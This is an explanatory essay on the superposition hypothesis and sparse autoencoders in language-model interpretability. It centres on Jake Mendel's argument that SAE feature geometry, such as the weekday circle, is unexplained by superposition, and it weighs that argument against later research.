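# Jake Mendel's argument that the geometry of sparse autoencoder features lies outside the superposition hypothesis

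## What do the superposition hypothesis and sparse autoencoders assume?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It turns the text into long lists of numbers and passes them from layer to layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. Between 2022 and 2024, much of the field came to rely on the superposition hypothesis and on a tool that follows from it, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). According to the hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than a list has numbers by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible lists, where directions may overlap slightly. An SAE is a separate network meant to recover those directions.

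In June 2024 Jake Mendel, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that the positions of the directions sparse autoencoders recover carry meaning that the hypothesis does not explain. The hypothesis already implied more about these positions than short summaries of it suggest, and whether Mendel is right depends a good deal on what it implied.

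### Features as directions

At a given layer, the model's state for one token (a word or piece of a word) is an activation vector x, a list of m numbers. The layer's activation space is the space of all vectors it can produce, with one dimension per number. Most of these numbers don't correspond to a single concept. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

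The alternative is to look for directions instead of single neurons. Call a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this token is a weekday", a feature. The linear representation hypothesis gives each feature i a fixed direction vᵢ and treats the activation as a weighted sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ

Here fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present, and it is zero when the feature is absent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic and Harvard paper that shaped most later work, separates two claims inside this, that activations break down into parts that make sense independently of each other and that those parts are directions. A feature may still be a complicated, nonlinear function of the text; only the step from strengths to activation vector is linear. The paper argues for linearity partly on the grounds that most of a network's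 arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step by taking a dot product with its direction. It also cites older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen".

Cosine similarity is the standard measure of how the directions of two vectors relate. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.03, so a value of 0.5 between two feature vectors is very unlikely to arise by chance.

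Whether two directions are orthogonal depends on the choice of inner product. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) contrasts the Anthropic account with a proposal by Park, Choe and Veitch, who correct the dot product for the covariance of the model's output vectors. Under their measure, concepts that can vary independently should be orthogonal even when their ordinary cosine similarity is not zero.

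### How sparse features share dimensions

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with m. Superposition uses these extra directions to represent more than m features. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the dot product with a neighbouring direction isn't quite zero.

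Three features in a plane show how a network can get away with it. Place three unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each pair has cosine similarity −0.5. Suppose feature 1 is active with strength 1 and the others are absent, so that x = v₁. Reading off all three features by dot product gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, but the last two should be 0. A ReLU, a common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the readings into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0, so in this case two dimensions store three features without error.

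The trick fails when more than one feature is active at once. With features 1 and 2 both at full strength, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the ReLU each active feature appears at half its true strength. With all three at full strength, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, two or more are active in about 1% of the cases where any feature is active. If each is active half the time, that figure rises to 57%. This is why the hypothesis needs features to be sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

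### Placement in the toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements on its own. They generated artificial inputs with n feature strengths, each zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the n strengths into m dimensions, as x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ, and then estimated each one as ReLU(vⱼ·x + bⱼ), where bⱼ is a learned offset. The loss weighted each feature's squared error by its importance Iⱼ.

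Without the ReLU, the network kept only the m most important features. With the ReLU, the result depended on sparsity. Given five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data again represented only two features, at right angles. When features were absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

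The mathematics behind this is short. When only feature i is active, at strength 1, the error it causes elsewhere is

Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ · ReLU(vⱼ·vᵢ + bⱼ)²

When the offset is zero, a negative dot product between two feature vectors adds nothing to the loss, while a positive one adds more the larger it is. The vectors therefore behave rather like charges repelling each other on a sphere, as in the Thomson problem in physics and chemistry.

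For identical features, equally important, equally sparse and independent, the resulting patterns were strikingly regular. Elhage and colleagues gave each feature a "dimensionality", the share of a dimension that it gets to itself:

Dᵢ = |vᵢ|² / Σⱼ (v̂ᵢ·vⱼ)²

where v̂ᵢ is vᵢ scaled to length 1. For the triangle above this is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values bunched at a few such fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons. Training had divided the space into small subspaces at right angles to each other, each holding one uniform polytope, a figure whose corners are all alike.

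Real features are not identical or independent, and for these the patterns change. Making one of the five features in a pentagon rarer let the other four crowd in on it, until at roughly 2.5 times rarer than the rest it vanished and the others snapped into two opposite pairs. More important for what follows are the experiments on features that occur together or exclude each other:

| Relation between features | Arrangement after training |
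|---|---|
| Identical and independent | Corners of uniform polytopes |
| Correlated (always active together) | Right angles where there is room; otherwise side by side; with less room still, merged into one direction |
| Anti-correlated (never active together) | In the same small subspace, ideally pointing in opposite directions |

In the toy model, correlated features cluster only when there are too few dimensions to keep them orthogonal. With two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the features within each set ended up nearly orthogonal to one another and overlapped mainly with those in the other set. This makes sense because overlap causes more interference between features that are often active at the same time.

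So the theory did cover how features are placed. It derives the angles between features from how important they are, how often they occur and which others they occur with. A feature's meaning affects the angles only through those statistics. The networks behind these results also only had to reconstruct the features. Elhage and colleagues did train another toy network to compute the absolute values of features in superposition, but they analysed its individual neurons rather than the angles between features. They thought superposition itself was likely to occur in real networks too, but called the geometric results much more uncertain.

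### The sparse autoencoder

If a model does store features this way, researchers would like to recover them. One method that Elhage and colleagues listed is to take an ordinary trained model and search for a set of directions that describes its activations, with more directions than there are dimensions. In autumn 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) both used SAEs to do this for language models.

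An SAE has two layers. The encoder computes a strength for each entry in a large dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

An entry of the dictionary is a latent (many papers, confusingly, say "feature"), and dᵢ is its decoder vector, the direction that it adds when active. Training adjusts eᵢ, dᵢ and the offsets to minimise, on average over many activations,

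‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises total activity, so the SAE has to reconstruct each activation with few latents, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this form. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ stops the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every decoder vector to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

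These equations already contain much of the superposition hypothesis. The decoder's output is always a sum of fixed directions, whatever the input. Each latent has a single non-negative strength, so it describes a ray, and a concept that occupied a plane or a curve would need several latents to cover it. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* compares the latents in such a case to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. The dictionary is designed to have more directions than the activation space has dimensions. The penalty favours sparse descriptions whether or not the model's own features are sparse. Claflin objects in *Feature Integration Spaces* that SAEs built on these assumptions reconstruct activations well but still fail to eliminate units with mixed meanings.

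The encoder is deliberately weak. It computes a dot product followed by a ReLU, which is about what one of the model's own layers can do. Recovering the sparsest description exactly is computationally hard, and Bricken and colleagues worried that stronger methods might find features that the model itself cannot access.

The loss has no term for the angles between decoder vectors, so any pattern in those angles comes from training on the activations. But the pattern may not reflect the model faithfully, because the sparsity penalty also affects it. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. They allowed that the penalty might produce these latents even if the model stores the word and the subject matter as two separate features. They suspected, though, that the model does use some combinations of word and subject, since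 these permit sharper predictions.

### Why SAEs were central in mid-2024

SAEs appealed to researchers partly for safety reasons. Researchers could check a complete list of a model's features for deception or manipulation, including kinds nobody had thought to test for, and SAEs looked like a way to get such a list. The forum announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* described the next main obstacle as engineering rather than science, and a reviewer on the same forum later ranked SAEs among the field's most important developments of the previous year or so.

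The 2023 work used a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In May 2024, a month before Mendel's post, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents responded to the same concept in different languages and in images. Setting a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation made the model describe itself as the bridge.

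The list was incomplete. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. The model could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them.

### Splitting, clusters and two-dimensional pictures

Larger dictionaries also changed which features were found, because one latent can split into several. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one "San Francisco" latent became two and then eleven as the dictionary grew. Latents can also merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the splits don't form a clean tree.

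When a latent splits, the resulting latents lie close together in activation space, as related latents generally do. Templeton and colleagues ranked latents by their cosine similarity to the Golden Gate Bridge latent. They found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio nearby, then Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and tourist spots such as the Isle of Skye further away.

To plot such arrangements, researchers reduce them to two dimensions, usually in one of two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points vary most and projects the points onto the top two. Straight lines stay straight, and distances can shrink but never grow, so points that look close may be far apart along a direction the plot omits. The plot also depends on which vectors are used. A commenter on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* found the order of the weekdays much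 easier to see in a PCA of activations reconstructed from the weekday latents than in a PCA of their decoder vectors.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space, then moves the points around a plane until linked ones sit together. The resulting map is fairly reliable about which points are neighbours, but much less reliable about the size and density of clusters and the gaps between them, because UMAP distorts distances differently in different regions. It can split a continuous ring into pieces, and with a small neighbour setting it will show clusters in pure noise. Bricken and colleagues used UMAP to map the decoder vectors of three dictionaries together, and saw tight clusters for base64, Arabic script and other contexts. The small angles between related vectors are firmer evidence here, since anyone can compute them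 without UMAP.

Bricken and colleagues wrote in October 2023 that those clusters did not match what the toy models had led them to expect. They had pictured features as separate and one-dimensional, repelling each other into roughly even spacing, but found related features close together. They suggested that this happens because related features are active together and, more centrally, because they have similar effects on the output. For example, the base64 latents for letters and for digits predict nearly the same next tokens, apart from digits, and so end up as neighbours. The toy models had no counterpart to this effect. Bricken and colleagues also raised the possibility that some features are not one-dimensional, but they still came away more confident that some version of the superposition hypothesis is true.

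## What is Mendel's argument, and does it hold?

In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, published on 24 June 2024, Mendel went further than Bricken and colleagues by arguing that even a perfect SAE would not explain why features are placed where they are.

### The copying test

Mendel starts from a definition of understanding. Someone who fully understands an activation space can describe it to another person, in concepts they both understand, well enough for that person to build a working equivalent. A model should be able to use the copy in the same way as the original, but the exact numbers can differ.

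Someone using an SAE would describe the activation space roughly as follows. It contains, say, 100 million features, each with a short description in plain language. Activations are weighted sums of the features' vectors, which can be in any nearly orthogonal arrangement. A more careful speaker might also include the correlations between features and treat the rest of the arrangement as random.

Today's SAEs fail this test because they reconstruct activations imperfectly and because the descriptions of their latents are too loose to predict exactly when each one fires and how strongly. Mendel assumes these problems away. Even with perfect reconstruction and perfect descriptions, the listener doesn't know which way each feature's vector should point. If the listener chooses the directions at random, the same features will fire on the same inputs, but Mendel claims that the copy will contain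 much less relevant information and that a model could do less with it.

The speaker could hand over the decoder matrix, the table of all the decoder vectors. Mendel counts this as cheating, because nobody understands what the numbers in the table mean. If the table were an explanation, the model's own weights would be one too.

In a reply to a comment, Mendel gave the example of token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. OpenAI's GPT-2 small has about 50,000 of them. An SAE with a larger dictionary could devote one latent to each token. It would reconstruct every embedding perfectly, and each latent would have a perfect description ("this token is 'Tuesday'"), but the list of latents wouldn't explain why training put each embedding where it did.

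Mendel is right that the random copy is less usable. Suppose a later layer has to work out which day comes next. If the seven weekday vectors are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order, a single rotation by a seventh of a turn takes every day to the next one. It also takes a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday to the point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday. A model retrained on the random copy could still do the task, because seven random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so a linear map from each day to the next still exists. But that map has to store seven separate associations, and the days take up seven dimensions instead of two. Mendel's claim about information needs qualifying. If a model can read the same features off both copies, both contain the same information about the text, but the random copy lacks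 information about how the features relate to each other.

### The evidence that placement matters

Mendel's first piece of evidence is a then-recent finding that some language models represent the days of the week around one circle and the months around another. Mendel stresses that the days are *in order*. High similarity among the weekdays would be less surprising, and so would a shared plane, since the toy models put mutually exclusive features into the same small subspace. But seven names can be placed around a circle in 360 ways, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and only one follows the calendar. For twelve months there are almost 20 million ways, so chance is not a serious explanation for the order.

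The other two pieces of evidence are UMAP plots and feature splitting. If the list of features captured everything important, anything left over in their placement would be noise, and a UMAP of the decoder vectors would look random. The real plots have enough structure that people can explore them for hours. Mendel takes splitting as a sign that a feature's location reflects its meaning, and as some evidence of a complicated hierarchy.

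This is weaker evidence than the circle. UMAP can produce clusters from noise, and any striking geometry needs a comparison with random data. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues made one for an earlier result, in which categories of concepts formed polytopes in a language model's representation space, and found that completely random concepts had the same geometry. This problem doesn't affect the small angles between related decoder vectors, but those angles only show that related features are neighbours, not that they have an arrangement as specific as the calendar.

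Mendel then argues that such structure is probably common. The weekday circle lies in a plane, which makes it easy to plot. Interpretability researchers already knew that small networks can do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) by moving around a circle, so they were primed to notice one. This looks like the streetlight effect, where people search where it is easiest to look. Mendel thinks it is more natural to assume that structure is everywhere than to assume superposition "plus an occasional circle".

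The appeal to a streetlight effect is the least secure step in the post. Such an effect would explain why researchers had missed other structure, but it isn't evidence that the structure exists. A commenter also pointed out that rotation around a circle is essentially the only nontrivial way to represent modular addition with linear maps, so circles should keep turning up whether or not anyone expects them. Eric Michaud, a co-author of the work on weekdays, replied that clear cases had been rare in the team's own search.

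### Do correlations close the gap?

The strongest objection comes from Adam Scherlis, who otherwise endorsed the argument in a later review of the post. He complained that the careful speaker's added phrase, "the correlations between features", gives "the entire game away", because the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the vectors themselves.

The mathematics supports Scherlis. If the columns of a matrix V are unit vectors, the entries of VᵀV are their cosine similarities. If a second set of vectors W in the same space has the same similarities, so that WᵀW = VᵀV, then W = QV, where Q is a rotation or reflection of the whole space. Similarly, a full table of distances between cities is enough to draw a map, but not to tell which way is north. A network can compensate for Q by adjusting the weights of its next layer, so the similarities leave out nothing of substance. A superposition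 hypothesis that includes all the pairwise similarities therefore already includes the circles, the clusters and the splits.

Whether Mendel's argument works therefore depends on what the hypothesis includes:

| What matters about placement | What this leaves out of the weekday circle |
|---|---|
| Only that vectors are nearly orthogonal | The circle and the order |
| Each feature's total interference from all others | The order |
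| Every pairwise similarity | Nothing, but the order has no explanation |

A commenter on the post thought the middle row was the fairest reading. On that reading, a feature's total overlap with the others matters, but not which features it overlaps with or how the total divides among them.

Seven unit vectors on a regular heptagon show what is wrong with this. Give them the names of the weekdays in order. Neighbouring days then have cosine similarity 0.62, days two steps apart −0.22 and days three steps apart −0.90. Every day has two others at each distance, so its total squared interference is

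2 × (0.62² + 0.22² + 0.90²) ≈ 2.5

Shuffling the names so that the order around the heptagon is Monday, Saturday, Wednesday, Tuesday, Friday, Sunday, Thursday leaves every day's total at 2.5, but Monday and Tuesday now point in nearly opposite directions. A hypothesis that includes only the totals fits this arrangement as well as it fits calendar order, which is the order in real models. The commenter called this version of the hypothesis "pretty well falsified", which seems right.

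The version with every pairwise similarity does change when the days are shuffled, since the similarity between Monday and Tuesday drops from 0.62 to −0.90. But it would have fit the shuffled week equally well. If the similarities are given, the hypothesis doesn't predict any particular arrangement, because it fits all of them. It is also no easier to understand than the decoder matrix. A list of 100 million features has about 5 quadrillion pairs, while the decoder matrix for a layer with 4,000 dimensions has 400 billion entries. Mendel was "on the fence" about whether a large correlation matrix counts as something a person understands, but by the post's own standard it shouldn't. The objection is correct about the phrase, but the argument still holds if Mendel drops the phrase or says which correlations are meant. Scherlis also thought that the tension between theory and experiment remained,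 and hadn't heard of an improved theory that resolved it.

Neuroscientists have used tables of this kind for years, as another commenter on the forum pointed out and Mendel acknowledges in a footnote. They treat a brain region's response as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, then compare regions, people or species by the distances between responses. The table of distances is useful for these comparisons because rotating the space or reordering the neurons doesn't change it. It also summarizes what a theory of the region has to explain.

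### Similar vectors and features that fire together

"Correlation" can also mean how often two features fire together, which is different from how similar their vectors are. Only the similarities determine how the vectors are arranged. Readers who know the toy models would think of firing first, because in those models firing statistics shape the arrangement.

The two can come apart completely. Imagine seven ideal weekday features, each active on a share p of all tokens, with never more than one active at a time. The correlation in firing between any two of them is

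−p / (1 − p)

When p is 1%, this correlation is about −0.01 for Monday and Tuesday and also for Monday and Thursday, so the firing statistics contain no information about the order of the days. If the seven features are also equally important, the loss in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues is the same for all 360 orders, because swapping the days' names leaves the training data unchanged. That theory could predict that the days share a plane but not their order, at least for features this symmetric.

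Joseph Bloom, who develops software for SAE research, looked at real weekday latents in GPT-2 small and saw that they tend to fire on several days, with different strengths. Their joint firing may therefore contain some of the order of the days. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) looked at latents more broadly and found that, at a coarse enough scale, groups that fire together also lie close together far more than they would under random placement. But the match isn't good enough to use joint firing and geometry interchangeably. When Michaud and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, they found the weekday and month circles, but grouping them by how often they fired together gave no interesting clusters.

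A third statistic, how often two words occur near each other in text, does contain the order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed that for two months, this frequency depends only on the time between them. They proved that this symmetry produces the circle in word embedding models, which are simpler relatives of language models. Their explanation attributes the order to regularities in language and doesn't rely on a shortage of dimensions. So the claim that "correlations" explain the geometry may be right, but only for a kind of correlation that the original toy models did not include.

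### Three kinds of theory

Mendel considers three ways the gap might close. The most pessimistic is that no general theory exists and researchers have to explain each circle, tetrahedron or dense region separately. Mendel finds this quite plausible but thinks it far too early to settle for it. Even if no general theory exists, a taxonomy of the common shapes would be useful.

A second possibility is a general theory that adds to superposition. Researchers would first list the features and then describe their placement with new concepts. The closest candidate in 2024 was the tree suggested by feature splitting, with broad latents as parents and narrower ones as children. The distance between two latents in the tree might measure how differently the rest of the network treats them. Mendel doubted that a tree would be enough, since it is hard to see how a tree could produce features arranged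 in a circle.

Bloom replied that a tree could still be a reasonable description at large scale, with weekday circles as local detail, and reported that hierarchical clustering gave some insight that UMAP did not. He also saw a practical use for such structure, since explaining a larger SAE means describing more latents. If the eleven San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary are variations on one parent, a person can describe the parent and the variations instead of eleven unrelated items.

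Chris Olah sketched another addition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a month after Mendel's post. He conceded that the toy models paper's definition of linear representation had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Only the second seemed essential to him. It requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity but not its meaning. A circle of weekdays can meet both conditions if moving around it changes the day and moving away from zero makes the day more strongly present. Olah suggested that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would support this view. The proposal allows the theory to include the circle, but it doesn't explain why the days come in order.

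The third possibility is a theory that replaces superposition and also explains why SAEs work as well as they do. Mendel gave this "quite substantial probability" and supported it with a thought experiment about a "semantic vector space", in which every sentence on the internet is a point and the distance between two points is their difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats lies near sentences about other blue things and about other boats. The points form clusters because people write many similar sentences, and a clustering algorithm would find groups that make sense. But the space is organised by distance in meaning, and the clusters are only a consequence. If training an SAE is like clustering, then interpretable latents are weaker evidence for superposition than they appear.

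A small example shows how this could happen. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), which Scherlis cites as an early hint that superposition is only part of the story, contrasts codes that have a separate unit for every combination of colour and shape with codes that represent colour and shape independently. Suppose a model represents them independently, with orthogonal unit vectors for blue, red, circle and square, and represents each object as the sum of its colour and its shape. An SAE with four latents could learn these four vectors. It could also learn one latent for each combination, such as "blue circle", and still reconstruct every object perfectly. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations, because it is 1.41 for one latent with strength √2 and 2 for two latents with strength 1. Each latent would then have a perfectly accurate description, but the list of descriptions would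 not show that the model represents colour and shape independently. The geometry of the latents would reveal this structure, since "blue circle" has similarity 0.5 with "blue square" and 0 with "red square".

This supports Mendel's warning about SAEs, but not the need for a new theory. If the latents are blue, red, circle and square, every similarity is zero and there is no geometry left to explain. Some of the structure in real dictionaries may likewise exist only because the SAE learned the wrong units. The weekday circle is harder to explain this way. Two axes are enough to describe it, but most days have a nonzero value on both, and any other pair of perpendicular axes in the plane would describe it equally well.

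Mendel adds two cautions to the thought experiment. The first is that activation spaces are not really semantic spaces. Data contain far more structure than a model uses, and a powerful enough method, such as a very nonlinear probe, will find some that the model can't use. An SAE can also miss structure that the model does use. Mendel proposes searching only for structure that the model could compute from its activations. The same caution applies to the post's own evidence, because a circle or cluster in a plot doesn't show that later layers use it. The second caution favours SAEs. As they reconstruct activations more accurately, with fewer active latents and better descriptions, their success becomes harder to explain with a rival theory, and it becomes more likely that the latents are the right description.

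### How to find a better theory

Mendel did not expect the usual course of SAE research to solve the problem, because nothing suggested that the next generation of SAEs would have featureless UMAPs or stop splitting. Even so, the first of the four approaches Mendel recommends is to train large SAEs and study their geometry. The findings would clearly be relevant to language models, and more examples might make a theory obvious, just as the weekday circle had already made Mendel's complaint much easier to state.

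Researchers could also work in the opposite order, first establishing that part of an activation space has a particular shape, such as a polyhedron or a curved surface, and then training an SAE on it. By comparing enough known shapes with the latents SAEs learn from them, they might learn to infer the shape from a decoder matrix.

Mendel was least sure about purely theoretical work as a separate project, but proposed some questions for it. One is whether there are spaces that an SAE can reconstruct perfectly but that are best understood in some other way. The example of colours and shapes is a small case of this, if a better list of features counts as another way. A harder version of the question is how many more structures become possible once the SAE makes errors of a realistic size.

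The approach that Mendel called underrated is to study toy networks whose correct explanation is known. Researchers could train a network to emulate a Boolean circuit (a set of AND, OR and NOT operations), work out by hand which circuit it has learned, and then check whether an SAE would have led them to it. Because they know the answer, they can settle disputes that they currently can't settle with language models. One such dispute is over how much feature geometry matters. Mendel thought it was not "insane" to hold that it doesn't matter at all, or to hold that it means SAEs have achieved almost nothing. Results from toy networks may not carry over to language models, so Mendel advised basing the networks on hypotheses about larger models and studying many different kinds.

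## How much meaningful geometry has been found, and can superposition explain it?

The weekday circle, Mendel's best evidence, came from a search for features that need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) first had to define such a feature in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, because any two ordinary features fill a plane when plotted against each other.

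### The circles and what models do with them

Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts. Dog breeds are an example of parts that are never active together, since each breed can have its own direction. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible. A continuous circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other (a point at the far right must have height zero), and rotating the circle doesn't remove this dependence.

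Real data rarely meet such strict conditions, so the team used two scores. The first is how much information each coordinate gives about the other, at the rotation that makes this smallest. The second is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin straight band. GPT-2's weekdays scored 0.95 bits and 48%, more circle-like than typical data on both scores. The 48% is still high because the days form seven clumps, and a line can always pass through two of them. Seven isolated points would even count as reducible under the strict formula, so it matters whether anything lies between the days. In Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, phrases placing an event very early or very late on a given day landed slightly towards the previous or the next day. This is close to the "midnight on Tuesday" test Olah had suggested.

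To find candidates, the team grouped SAE decoder vectors by cosine similarity. If an SAE covered a circle with very few latents, most points would need several of them at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE is more likely to learn many latents that point at different parts of the circle, and neighbouring ones will have similar directions. For each group, the team rebuilt the activations from that group's latents alone and examined them with PCA. The team then ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 small by combining two scores. The weekdays came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The team had already picked out these three by eye, so their ranks mainly test whether the scores work. When the team combined the scores differently, the months fell to 105th.

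To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them calendar arithmetic, such as naming the day two days after Monday:

| Model | Weekday problems correct (of 49) | Month problems correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing among the days or months | 7 | 12 |

They then intervened on Llama and Mistral. At the token for the starting day, they fitted a linear map from the five most variable directions to a circle with the days in order. They moved the activation to a different day's place on the circle, set everything else at that token to its average, and measured how far the model's output shifted toward the answer for the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points all over the plane in Mistral, they found that the angle encoded the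 day.

The plane from clustering decoder vectors also shifted the model's preference at layer 8 of Mistral, by 2.01 logits (the units of a model's raw scores), compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. At layer 6, the plane still shifted the preference by 2.32 logits, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had no useful effect. This answers Mendel's caution that a model may not use a pattern seen in a plot, at least for these two models and tasks.

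GPT-2, by contrast, has the circles but does calendar arithmetic no better than chance, so that task is unlikely to be why they formed. It may use them for something else.

### How common are such shapes?

Mendel thought structure of this kind was probably everywhere. Michaud replied with reasons to doubt this. The team had plotted 500 of the GPT-2 groups, and about a dozen looked possibly interesting. Several of these were simple lines, such as one from Republican to Democrat. Of about 2,000 groups from Mistral 7B, only the weekdays and the months were clearly interesting. Michaud added that the method might be too limited, that the models or SAEs might be too small, or that some geometry might not be obvious in PCA plots.

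The last of these caveats has some support. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted Mistral's representations of weekdays and months in three dimensions instead of two. Both circles weave up and down through the third dimension, which the earlier plots had hidden. Since two-dimensional plots missed part of the best-known example, they could miss other examples entirely.

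*The Geometry of Concepts*, an early survey by several of the same researchers, looked for structure in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at three scales. At the smallest scale, the researchers searched for parallelograms and trapezoids, such as one with Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern at its corners. A first search of the decoder vectors found mostly noise. In the model's activations, the shapes became much clearer after the team removed directions unrelated to meaning, such as word length. At the middle scale, latents for code and mathematics occupied a region of their own. Latents that fired together also tended to lie close together, and two tests measured this match at 74 and 954 standard deviations above chance. At the largest scale, the cloud of decoder vectors was far wider in some directions than in others. The researchers said they had not explained why any of this structure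 forms.

Mendel was right that decoder vectors are far from randomly placed, and this is true at every scale anyone has checked. The claim that exact shapes like the calendar are common had much less support in 2024.

### Letting features have more than one dimension

Engels and colleagues proposed a repair to the theory, the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis. It replaces each feature's single strength with a short list of numbers, and each direction with a small subspace:

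x = Σᵢ Vᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is the list of coordinates for feature i (two for a weekday circle), and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span its subspace. Features are still sparse and still far outnumber the dimensions. Any unit vector in one feature's subspace must be nearly orthogonal to any unit vector in another's.

Olah took a similar position in a July 2024 note for Anthropic. It implies that a circle of weekdays shrinks towards zero as the feature weakens. This matches the GPT-2 data, which varied most in intensity and had an overall shape closer to a cone. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change. But if features did not add up linearly, researchers would have to rethink a great deal, including how to interpret a model's weights.

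In the published version of their paper, Engels and colleagues describe a consensus on this point and cite Mendel among those who contributed to it. The circles are linear in that each lies in a small flat subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. This settles what "linear" and "non-linear" mean here, but it leaves Mendel's question open. The revised hypothesis allows a circle of weekdays in shuffled order as readily as one in calendar order. It also doesn't help explain the clusters, unless each cluster is really one large feature, because it predicts that separate features will be nearly orthogonal. Of the three outcomes Mendel considered, it belongs with theories that add to superposition, but it adds only a way to describe the circle.

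### The counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed case so far comes from Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

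The team wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for latents that track the character count in a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. They found ten. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and as it fades, the next becomes active. The ranges are wider at higher counts. For most counts, two latents are active.

This pattern suggested that the latents were tiling a curve. To see the curve, the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance, and in those dimensions the counts formed a twisted curve resembling a helix. The ten latents alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors.

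Removing this six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the current line was 42 characters long and the next word was "aluminum". The team could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the average for the true character count with the average for another count within the six dimensions.

The model's attention heads, the parts that fetch information from earlier tokens, use the shape directly. Line widths lie on their own curve, and one head rotates the two curves so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is then strongest when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. Other heads do the same with different offsets, and together they give a fine estimate of the characters remaining. A single dimension could not support this comparison, because the product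 of two positions along it keeps growing with both instead of peaking where they match.

Gurnee and colleagues say that the latents and the curve describe the same thing. Up to reconstruction error, the ten latents and their interactions describe the counting fully, but they break one rotation into many separate interactions. The team calls the extra work a "complexity tax". Their conclusion is milder than Mendel's because they treat the dictionary as a true description, but they agree with him that someone who stopped at the list of latents would miss something simple and important. The team needed both descriptions, since its early attempts to find the mechanism without latents had made little progress.

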